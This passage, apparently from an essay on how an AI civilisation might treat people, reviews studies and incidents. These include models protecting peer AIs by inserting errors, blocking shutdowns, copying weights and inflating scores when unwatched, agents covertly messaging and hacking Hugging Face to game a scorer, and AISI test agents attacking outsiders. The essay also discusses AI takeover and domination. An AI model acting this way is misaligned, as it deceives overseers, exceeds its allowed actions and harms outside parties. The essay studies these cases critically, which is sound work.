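A mild preference can produce a ratio of ten to one if the model's answers depend little on the number of people. If two groups have the same slope *a*, one life in the first is worth exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂) ÷ *a*) lives in the second. A gap of 0.46 between *b*₁ and *b*₂ gives a ratio of 1.6 when *a* is 1, and a ratio of 10 when *a* is 0.2. The ratio is also less reliable because the questions forced a choice, with no option to rate all lives as equal. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings hardly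 changed when they reworded the questions, translated them into six other languages and placed them in long programming logs, but every version still forced a choice.

It is also unclear how far the rankings guide what a model does. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave their top-ranked option a little over 60% of the time. These questions also tested only the models' answers, not their actions.

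Even taken at face value, the results show that GPT-4o gave human wellbeing some weight, since otherwise there would be no exchange rate between it and AI wellbeing. That weight was far more than the trillionth that Christiano and Soares argued about. The answers are consistent with GPT-4o having some concern for itself and some for people, though more for some people than others. Larger models also tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. But they were less willing than smaller ones to have their values changed, which would be good news about an AI civilisation only if its values were already good. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't mean present models actively resist retraining.

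### A preference for machine-written text

AI systems could also harm people through favouritism, without wishing anyone ill. In studies of job discrimination, researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, adapted this method by showing language models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a language model, and asking which to buy. GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description 88% of the time. Human research assistants, who didn't know who had written what, preferred GPT-4's version in 28% of comparisons.

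The same experiment with scientific abstracts gave less clear results. GPT-4 chose its own abstracts 77% of the time, but the research assistants also preferred them, choosing them 60% of the time, so the model may partly have been recognising better writing. Laurito and colleagues describe their human sample as small and preliminary.

Their final version, published in PNAS in 2025, added film summaries and used the same five models as writers and judges. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt its results from 21,828 valid choices to test whether each model favours its own writing in particular. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was to every judge and how much each judge liked AI text in general, he found an advantage of 1.9 percentage points for a model's own text, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. His analysis would almost certainly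 have detected an advantage of five points, but could easily have missed one of two or three. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

This looks like a shared taste in prose, with little sign of loyalty to one's own kind, but it could still ruin people. On these figures, a seller who writes her own descriptions and competes with ones written by GPT-4 would make 64% of the sales to human buyers, but only 5% to 23% of the sales to these models. She can solve the problem by paying for a chatbot to write her descriptions, a cost that Laurito and colleagues compare to a tax. They also consider a future in which companies keep the best models for their own agents, leaving her unable to buy that help. Of the four attitudes, indifference fits best, because the models were choosing products without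 considering the seller's livelihood.

### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, for something closer to loyalty. The researchers gave each model a task and information about its past dealings with another AI, which could be shut down if the model did the task properly. Dawn Song of Berkeley, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the instructions never mentioned protecting the other AI.

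All eight models protected the other AI at least some of the time. They put deliberate errors in their work, changed settings to block the shutdown, or copied the other AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Some inflated the other AI's marks only when they thought nobody was watching. The models protected even AIs that had been uncooperative, though they protected cooperative ones more often. The highest rate for any combination of model and situation was 99%, but this doesn't mean that models nearly always behave this way.

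Fortune (2026) later reported the researchers' possible explanations. The models may be copying the human instinct to protect others, they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or there may be "something resembling AI solidarity". The difference matters to people because an aversion to harm could cover humans too, whereas solidarity among AIs would exclude them. Other researchers repeated the core experiments on five of the models and found the same effect. They also replaced the AI being protected with a human employee who might be fired, and found no significant difference in how far the models went to protect each. This counts against solidarity, although a larger experiment might find a difference.

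If the motive is an aversion to harm, it is closer to benevolence than to the other attitudes. But the models acted on it by deceiving the people in charge of them. An AI civilisation with this disposition might treat people kindly but never let them switch off any of its members.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of these then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices and describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which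 is publicly available.

Roughly a third of the exercises could not be solved in the permitted way, and agents given those exercises looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

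The investigators had AI systems analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Many had several motives, and none of the listed motives was to harm Hugging Face or its users. The agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials resembles the resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. It also counters the objection that a program would never look beyond the board for ways to win.

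Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it considered this manipulative, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did so.

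The agents were much more considerate towards each other. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the result. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, several risked ending their own runs for the group, though some hesitated until others pressed them. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain part of this behaviour.

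The incident is also relevant to Agar's hope that many AIs living side by side would restrain the dangerous ones. The veto on the email is a small example of such restraint. But more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined in. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so this is a poor test of what a more varied population would do. However, an AI civilisation might well consist largely of copies too.

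The evidence about motives has weaknesses. Three people had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had lied. They also could not run the main research model themselves. These problems affect the exact counts more than the general picture, which fits indifference towards outsiders, with a few exceptions, and a much warmer attitude towards fellow agents.

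### An incident at a British institute

Later that month, agents also attacked outsiders during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI (2026) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's report that 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals also depend on how many runs each model made, so they alone do not show that Mythos 5 is more dangerous. The attempts failed, and Willison (2026) quotes the institute's statement that it knows of no real-world harm.

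Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not anticipated how serious the activity would be. The institute had contributed to the problem. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, it had switched off some of the models' cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. It also hadn't spelled out the limits of the exercise.

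An agent asked to test one system shouldn't need to be told which others to leave alone, but in an exercise it may assume that everything it comes across is part of the exercise. If these agents made that mistake, their behaviour is weak evidence of how they regard people. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not make it, because they wrote that they were outside their task. In the British test, the institute also found no unauthorised action in 112 runs.

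### Systems that people can still switch off

An AI civilisation would lack some of the conditions that affect how all these systems behave, such as knowing that people are watching. Some models in the peer-preservation experiments behaved better when they thought they were being watched, so good results in a company's tests may be partly due to the models knowing they are being tested.

The agents also depended on people, who owned the machines and could end the agents' runs whether or not the agents agreed. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the attack soon faded. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut these agents down. The agents' willingness to give up their own runs is also weak evidence about a civilisation whose members expect to exist for centuries.

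Training can also change a system's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias decreased, even on questions outside the training data. Developers can presumably train away some of the conduct seen in July, but an AI civilisation would decide for itself what to train into its successors.

Bad behaviour by today's systems is a little more informative than good behaviour, because it happened while people could still detect and correct it. But neither directly shows how an AI civilisation would behave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to pass a test, and an AI civilisation would have no human examiners to satisfy. It still seems likely that a group of agents in such a civilisation could treat outsiders as unimportant while pursuing an ordinary goal, and could notice the ethical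 problem without stopping.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers say they want something different. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it works with and about the world, but for now to give even higher priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. Claude may refuse a task and argue against it, but may not lie, sabotage work or escape human control to get its way. It should not join other AIs in doing these things, and should report them if they try. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so Claude might have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct them. Of the four attitudes, Anthropic is aiming for benevolence, with human control as a safeguard in case training fails to produce it.

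OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024, relies less on care. It sets out whose instructions take priority and bars models from pursuing goals of their own, such as staying in operation or gathering resources. Under the spec, a model should not even set out to benefit humanity without instructions. A system that fully met this standard would have none of the four attitudes and would treat people as well or as badly as its instructions and built-in limits required.

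The models' behaviour in tests only partly matches these intentions. Claude models were among those that protected other AIs by deceiving people, and Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in the British test. The missing safeguards are only a partial excuse, because a model that cared enough about strangers would not have needed them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face plainly went beyond their instructions. But OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the research model, so outsiders can't tell whether the Model Spec failed or played little part in the training.

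The difference between the two documents would also matter if human control ended. A model built only to follow instructions would have no guidance on how to treat people once the instructions stopped, while one that really cared about people would still have a reason to treat them well. So far, researchers have tested for such care only in systems that people could retrain or switch off.

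## Whether an AI civilisation would share its knowledge and technology

An AI civilisation that wanted people to be healthy could send them medicines. It could also explain how the medicines work, or help people build the laboratories and factories to develop and make their own. People would be well in all three cases as long as the help continued, but if it stopped, how well they coped would depend heavily on which kind of help they had received.

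### A cure, an explanation and a laboratory

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and some strains resist most of the usual drugs. Suppose an AI civilisation invents a pill that cures every strain in a week, and shares only the pill. Deaths fall almost to zero. Chemists analyse the pill and find a molecule that they cannot make or explain. The disease comes back if the deliveries stop, and doctors can only ask for a different pill if the bacterium becomes resistant.

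Suppose the civilisation also shares its knowledge. It explains that the pill blocks a protein the bacterium needs to build its cell wall, and that patients with a certain gene break the pill down too slowly. Doctors can give those patients a smaller dose and watch for strains in which the protein is changing. Researchers can look for other molecules that block the protein. But they still can't manufacture the original pill if that takes machines only the civilisation has.

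The power to produce is the ability to develop new cures. A factory that made only this pill would protect people if deliveries stopped, but not if a resistant strain appeared. To treat that strain, they would need laboratories, trained researchers and probably AI systems like the ones that found the first pill. They could then also work on diseases that the civilisation had ignored. People might have this power without the knowledge, if the laboratory were fully automated and they only had to name the disease.

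### Why it might share

A civilisation that cared about people's health would share its medicines, but it might see little reason to explain them. If its deliveries never failed, patients would live just as long without an explanation. It would have more reason to explain if it cared about what people want, since many people want to understand the world and dislike depending on others. A kind civilisation with some foresight might also worry that a war could destroy it or that its values could change. People who could make their own medicines would be more likely to survive either event.

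Trade gives a weaker reason to share knowledge. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value before seeing it and no longer need to pay once they have. People buying science from an AI civilisation might be unable to judge it even after seeing it. Pills are easier to sell because patients can see whether they recover. A seller who wants repeat business also has a reason not to share the means of making them. Trade would therefore mostly bring people finished goods, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that they could keep paying for them.

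The civilisation might also want capable human partners. If nearly all its members were copies of a few systems, one software fault could disable most of them at once, and people who could run power stations and laboratories by themselves might help to restart them. Human scientists might also notice mistakes that all the copies shared. To be useful, these partners would need knowledge and some productive capacity, which would also make them better able to fight the civilisation. It would therefore have to trust them or be strong enough not to fear them.

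### The danger of misuse

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagined, for example, that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone could have destroyed a city, and governments could hardly have banned glass, metal and batteries.

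Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless people leave their present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

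An AI civilisation might have made many more discoveries than people have. Suppose one of them is how to make such a weapon, and each person with the means to make it has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. If 1,000 licensed scientists have the means, people can expect one attack every thousand years on average. If 100 million people have them, they can expect 100 attacks a year, even though nobody has become more violent.

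The tuberculosis pill is nearly harmless by this standard, but a laboratory that can design a drug to kill one bacterium might also be able to design a more dangerous bacterium. The civilisation could still supply a laboratory that rejected certain requests, or share one on condition that it could watch everyone who used it. Bostrom discussed surveillance close enough to stop almost any individual from using a black ball, while recognising how badly governments could abuse it. Sharing would also be less dangerous if the civilisation could protect people so well that attacks failed.

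People would find it hard to check whether a refusal was justified. A civilisation that only wanted to stay ahead could also claim that a technology was too dangerous, and people could not test the claim without the knowledge they had asked for. An AI civilisation could make its claim more believable by sharing everything that was plainly safe, or by explaining the danger to a few people whom others trusted.

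### Advantage, cost and culture

Stronger societies have often tried to keep technology to themselves. British law restricted skilled workers from taking their trades abroad until 1824, and Britain kept controls on exports of machinery until 1843. These laws had limited success. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run a cotton mill in Derbyshire, memorised the designs, sailed to America in 1789 and soon had a spinning mill working in Rhode Island. An AI civilisation could keep secrets from people more easily, because people could not memorise designs they did not understand. But any of its members who disagreed with the policy could pass the designs on.

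Energy is less of an obstacle to sharing knowledge than to sharing goods, because copying a text takes almost none. Teaching takes more. If each of eight billion people had an AI tutor that used a kilowatt of power, the tutors would use 8 terawatts, or 40% of the 20 terawatts with which the civilisation in the waste-heat example begins. After ten yearly doublings of its industry, they would use only 0.04%. A civilisation that cared slightly about people might therefore give them a library in its early years, when tutors would take so much of its power, and never provide the tutors later.

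An AI civilisation might also withhold technology to protect the recipients' way of life. *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952), by the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, describes how a new tool disrupted the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people in northern Queensland. Only men made and owned stone axes, and women and young people had to borrow them. The men got the stone through trading partners they met at yearly gatherings. Then missionaries gave steel axes to anyone they thought deserving, including women and boys. Older men began borrowing axes from people who had always borrowed from them, and they had less reason to keep up their trading partnerships.

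However, the women and boys may have been glad of their axes. An outsider who withholds a tool to preserve a custom takes the side of those who benefit from the custom. If the outsider withheld a tuberculosis cure, people would die for the sake of their culture without having been asked. The missionaries' mistake is a reason to ask people first and to introduce some things slowly, but it hardly justifies refusing medicine to those who want it.

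### When nobody can follow the explanation

Even a civilisation that held nothing back might fail to share its knowledge, because people might not understand it. *Catching Crumbs from the Table* (2000), a very short story by the American writer Ted Chiang in the journal Nature, is written as an editorial from a future scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. The discoveries now come from "metahumans", people whom a gene therapy before birth has made vastly more intelligent. They exchange findings from brain to brain, and ordinary scientists receive only a poor translation. Human scientists now interpret metahuman work by studying the translations, taking metahuman devices apart to see how they work, and watching metahuman research sites from a distance.

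The humans in the story have plenty of finished goods and are in no danger. Some of them call interpreting metahuman science a waste of time, and compare it to Native Americans studying how to smelt bronze when they could get steel tools from Europeans. The editor replies that human researchers may notice uses that metahumans overlook, because metahumans no longer share human concerns. For example, humans might find a way to raise the intelligence of people already born, whom the existing therapy cannot help. People therefore have a practical reason to want knowledge even when goods are plentiful, since the supplier may never think of the product they need.

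People can benefit from things they don't understand. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. But those pharmacologists could run experiments that their rivals could follow, whereas Chiang's humans can catch up only if they stop being ordinary humans.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians were in a milder version of this position on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced largely by a model it had not released. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, which OpenAI selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

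About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* describes. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results had gone out without full verification.

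Experts have been slow to confirm the unchecked results, partly because there are so many. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven that seemed relevant, only one of which had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected that most of the proofs would be right or fixable, but that some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

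A successful Lean check makes a mistake in the logic very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem and matches the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, together with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code and the paper don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. If he's right, mathematicians can trust the theorem, but the paper doesn't explain the proof in the code.

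At the time of the October release, almost nobody understood the new proofs. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems computers cannot efficiently find better approximate answers than known methods give. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards such a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, so she asked GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, to piece together claims scattered across it. She called the central construction "alien craziness" but thought there was a lot to learn from it. Her work resembles that of Chiang's interpreters, except that she had an AI to help.

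Later proofs have been even harder to read. A committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. They did so after checking that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right theorem. The committee members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

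On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years full-time. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* notes that Alpöge does not yet understand all of the proof's arguments. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the computer checks and found no errors. He has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove.

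People are not yet in the position of Chiang's humans. Mathematicians took about three years to be sure of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003, and they have had these proofs for only weeks. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that a human mathematician, Tadeusz Balaban, developed in the 1980s. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, mathematicians are also studying a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

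Some of the difficulty also comes from bad writing. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel of nine mathematicians, had addressed this a week before the October release. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to have their models rewrite proofs in the usual style, with friendly introductions and proper credit to earlier work. When nobody understands a paper, it asks companies to help pay for the work of understanding it, but not to direct that work. An AI civilisation could presumably write far better explanations, and their quality would show how much it wanted people to follow. But some truths may have no proof short enough for a person to read.

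### What the companies kept

In the medical example, a checked theorem is like the pill, understanding the proof is like knowing why the pill works, and the model is like the laboratory. OpenAI has shared many theorems and a little understanding of their proofs. It says it is working to release the model responsibly, but for now mathematicians cannot use it on their own problems. AGMAI warned that research on private models could create a two-tier system in which companies advance faster than everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

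The release could even make people share less with each other. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, warned in September that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. In the passage that Willison quotes, Tao feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas.

These decisions reveal little about whether AI systems are generous, because people made them. OpenAI decided which results to publish and when, and AGMAI could only advise. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI also restricted the strongest hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. This is a present-day example of withholding technology for fear of misuse. The companies also want customers, prestige and a lead over their rivals, while an AI civilisation might not want any of these.

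### Messages from the stars

People have long discussed a similar question about extraterrestrials. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman complained that many discussions of contact assume a particular scenario that reflects the author's hopes and fears. They sorted a wide range of scenarios by whether contact would help people, harm them or make little difference. A cooperative civilisation might help to end hunger and disease. Another might do harm unintentionally, for example by passing on an infection or dangerous information. One that valued all life equally might even harm people deliberately to protect other forms of life.

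According to the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973, extraterrestrials know about the Earth but deliberately avoid contact, treating it as a nature reserve. This could explain why nobody has heard from them. The idea is hard to test, and it requires every civilisation within reach to stay silent, since contact from just one would end the isolation. An AI civilisation that adopted such a policy for people's sake would likewise need all its members to follow it.

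The comparison with extraterrestrials fails in three ways. A civilisation a hundred light years away could send knowledge by radio but could hardly send goods such as pills, whereas an AI civilisation on Earth would probably find goods easier to share than knowledge. Extraterrestrials would also start without a common language, while AI systems have learned from human writing, including detailed accounts of what people suffer from. Finally, an AI civilisation could not hide its existence, because people built its ancestors. It could withdraw and stop helping, but people would remember what its technology could do and would probably try to rebuild it.

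### Japan and its teachers

In some past encounters between human societies, the weaker side learned a great deal from the stronger. Western powers forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s and imposed treaties that limited its tariffs and let foreigners answer to their own consuls instead of Japanese courts. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the new government hired thousands of foreign engineers, teachers and officers as a temporary measure. At the Imperial College of Engineering in Tokyo, which opened in 1873 under the Scottish engineer Henry Dyer, foreign staff trained the graduates who later replaced them.

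Japan's navy went through all three levels of sharing. It won the battle of Tsushima in 1905 with a British-built flagship, the *Mikasa*. A few years later it ordered the battlecruiser *Kongō* from the British firm Vickers, sent engineers to learn from its construction, and built three sister ships in Japan. After that Japan built its own capital ships. Foreign consuls lost their jurisdiction in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Japan kept its independence throughout but used its new power to annex Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910, so worries about how recipients will use technology are not always a pretext.

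Britain built one of the world's largest railway networks in colonial India, but until independence India imported most of its locomotives and built only several hundred. Indian workers learned to run and repair the engines, while most of the industry that built them stayed in Britain. Unlike Japan, India had no government of its own to decide what to buy, whom to hire and when to send the foreigners home.

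Japan also had advantages that people might lack under an AI civilisation. British, French, German and American suppliers competed for its business, so it could switch between them. People would have a similar choice only if several AI powers existed and did not agree on what to withhold. Japanese students could learn whatever their teachers knew, because their minds were equally capable. The technology also advanced slowly enough for Japan to catch up. It took roughly forty years to go from hiring foreign engineers to building modern warships. If an AI civilisation grew for forty years at the rate in the waste-heat example, it would be using about 6% of the Sun's output by the end, and its science would probably have changed beyond recognition.

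People would not need to catch up with everything an AI civilisation knows to make their own tuberculosis drugs, just as Japan built its own ships while Britain still had the larger navy. But people would need methods simple enough for them to learn, and an AI civilisation willing to teach them and let them manage without its help.

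## Freedom under a benevolent superior power

Japan could send its foreign engineers home once it no longer needed them, but people living beside a generous AI civilisation might be unable to send the AIs away, even if they received far more than Japan did. They might be healthy and rich, and do as they liked without anyone ever stopping them. Philosophers disagree about whether such people would be free, because they disagree about what freedom is.

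### The master who never gives an order

A slave in ancient Rome might have a master who is fond of him, a comfortable house, and a doctor when he is ill. He might spend his days as he pleases because his master never gives him orders. The law would still allow the master to whip or sell him at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a well-meaning master mostly leaves his slaves alone, as a standard example in the debate about freedom.

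The slave's welfare is high, meaning his life goes well for him. He also has plenty of what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people. If freedom is only negative liberty, he may be freer than a poor citizen whom the tax collector visits every month.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of republicanism, rejects this conclusion. Republicanism here means a tradition of thought about freedom that goes back to Rome. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit identifies freedom with not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". On his definition, one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Power is arbitrary in this sense if the people it affects cannot control how its holder uses it, even if that use is neither random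 nor cruel. A master therefore dominates a slave even without giving an order. A tax collector who has to follow a law that citizens made and can change interferes with them but does not dominate them.

The slave might still have considerable personal autonomy, since he can form his own aims and act on them for as long as the master allows it. Epictetus studied philosophy while he was a slave and became one of the most influential Stoics, whereas many free Romans presumably adopted their neighbours' aims.

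Collective self-government means that a group makes the rules it lives under. The slaves on the estate have none, however kind their master is. A group can govern itself while leaving some individuals unfree. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, so men continued to make the rules for women as well as themselves. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) is willing to assume that the domination of a group matters because of its effect on the people in it. On that view, an AI civilisation that took over a parliament's powers would wrong the citizens rather than the nation as a separate entity.

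### Sparrow's case against a friendly master

Many researchers have asked how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, used Pettit's theory to argue that even complete success would leave people unfree. His argument has four premises:

1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices and the other cannot check its power.
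2. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices, and people could not check its power.
3. Friendliness changes what a superintelligence wants to do, but not what it is able to do.
4. People who live under domination are not free.

Sparrow rejected the objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary because it would interfere only in people's interests. He argued that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Its holder must justify decisions in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop the holder, by overthrow if necessary. An AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would be listening to reason, but it would not be hostage to reason if nobody could stop it when it no longer listened.

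Sparrow also applied what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which holds that free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People living under a superior AI would have reason to please it, much as pets please their owners, and to worry about how it would react to their plans. Sparrow concluded that anyone who thinks AI research might lead to superintelligence should reconsider doing it at all.

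An AI civilisation that is more capable than humanity and needs no human labour satisfies the second premise almost by definition. The eyeball test is less reliable, because it measures how people feel. An AI that was very good at conversation could make people feel like its equals without giving them any power over it.

### Luck's comparison with God

The philosopher Morgan Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would have to be bad. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) restates Sparrow's argument that because we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us, and so should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. He then replaces the superintelligence with God, conceived as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. God might mean well and listen to people's wishes, but nobody could overthrow God or meet God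 as an equal. Sparrow's reasons apply just as well to God, so anyone who accepts them should hope that God does not exist.

Luck expects many people will not want to accept this, including some who don't believe in God. He suggests they reject the premise that we should want to be free. Instead, we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while leaving room for someone to interfere when that is right. In his example, humanity becomes corrupted by luxury and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI that could not act against human interests would have to allow the attacks, so Luck thinks it would be better to have one that could and would stop them, even though it dominates people. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children would lose intimacy and good care if parents had no uncontrolled power over them.

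The example gives a good reason to limit human power, but republicans already accept such limits. In the story, humanity has uncontrolled power over the aliens, so a republican would want someone to restrain humanity. The restrainer's own power need not be unchecked, since humans and aliens could control it together.

The comparison with God is also more useful for deciding what to hope for than for deciding what to build. Luck's God is perfectly good by definition, whereas an AI's developers may have made mistakes, and its good behaviour would not prove that it was kind. Luck himself says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort of agent to dominate people, and he does not claim that adults are like children. Sparrow grants that people might sometimes have good reason to accept such a master. The two mainly disagree about how bad the loss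 of freedom would be.

### Benefits, fixed limits and the powers people already live under

Someone whose daughter is dying of tuberculosis might gladly accept an AI master in exchange for a cure. Pettit's theory allows for such trade-offs, because domination comes in degrees. A power that controls only water supplies takes away less freedom than one that also controls marriage and speech. Benefits can justify accepting a loss of freedom, but they don't reduce that loss.

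Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI gaining power does not by itself show that people lose theirs. A woman with an AI doctor and an AI engineer can achieve more of her aims than before, although she may have lost the power to do anything the AI opposes.

Perhaps developers could build an AI unable to override human choices. Sparrow thinks an AI that merely never wants to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To preserve people's freedom, its designers would have to make that desire impossible. He doubts that an AI with such fixed desires would be a real agent, or that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Luck answers the doubt about agency well by pointing out that most people cannot form a real desire to torture a child for fun but are still agents.

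Another disadvantage of fixed limits is that they bind later generations to the judgement of the people who set them. Suppose developers in 2030 permanently forbid an AI to override "informed human choices". In 2130, the AI cannot act on a whim, but it still uses the developers' definition of "informed", and nobody alive can change it. If people could change the definition, they would have more control, but so would anyone who could influence them.

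*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) raises another problem for the hope that good character could replace fixed limits on an AI. If Aristotle was roughly right about virtue, a flourishing intelligent agent has dignity and self-confidence, chooses its own projects and resists arbitrary interference. People admire these traits in each other, but they would give a superintelligence reasons to resist human control.

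Another reply is that people already live under powers they cannot match. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. If so, everyone always lives under some domination, and an AI civilisation would only be another source of it. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that this argument misunderstands the republican idea. Whether Simpson is right depends largely on whether a crowd of strangers has power over you merely because they could combine against you. An AI civilisation would be in a stronger position than such a crowd, because it would already be organised.

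Governments also need people to carry out their orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the armed police and soldiers waiting nearby did not attack them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. An AI civilisation would not need human soldiers or police, so people could not protect themselves by refusing to serve.

### Who would enforce the limits?

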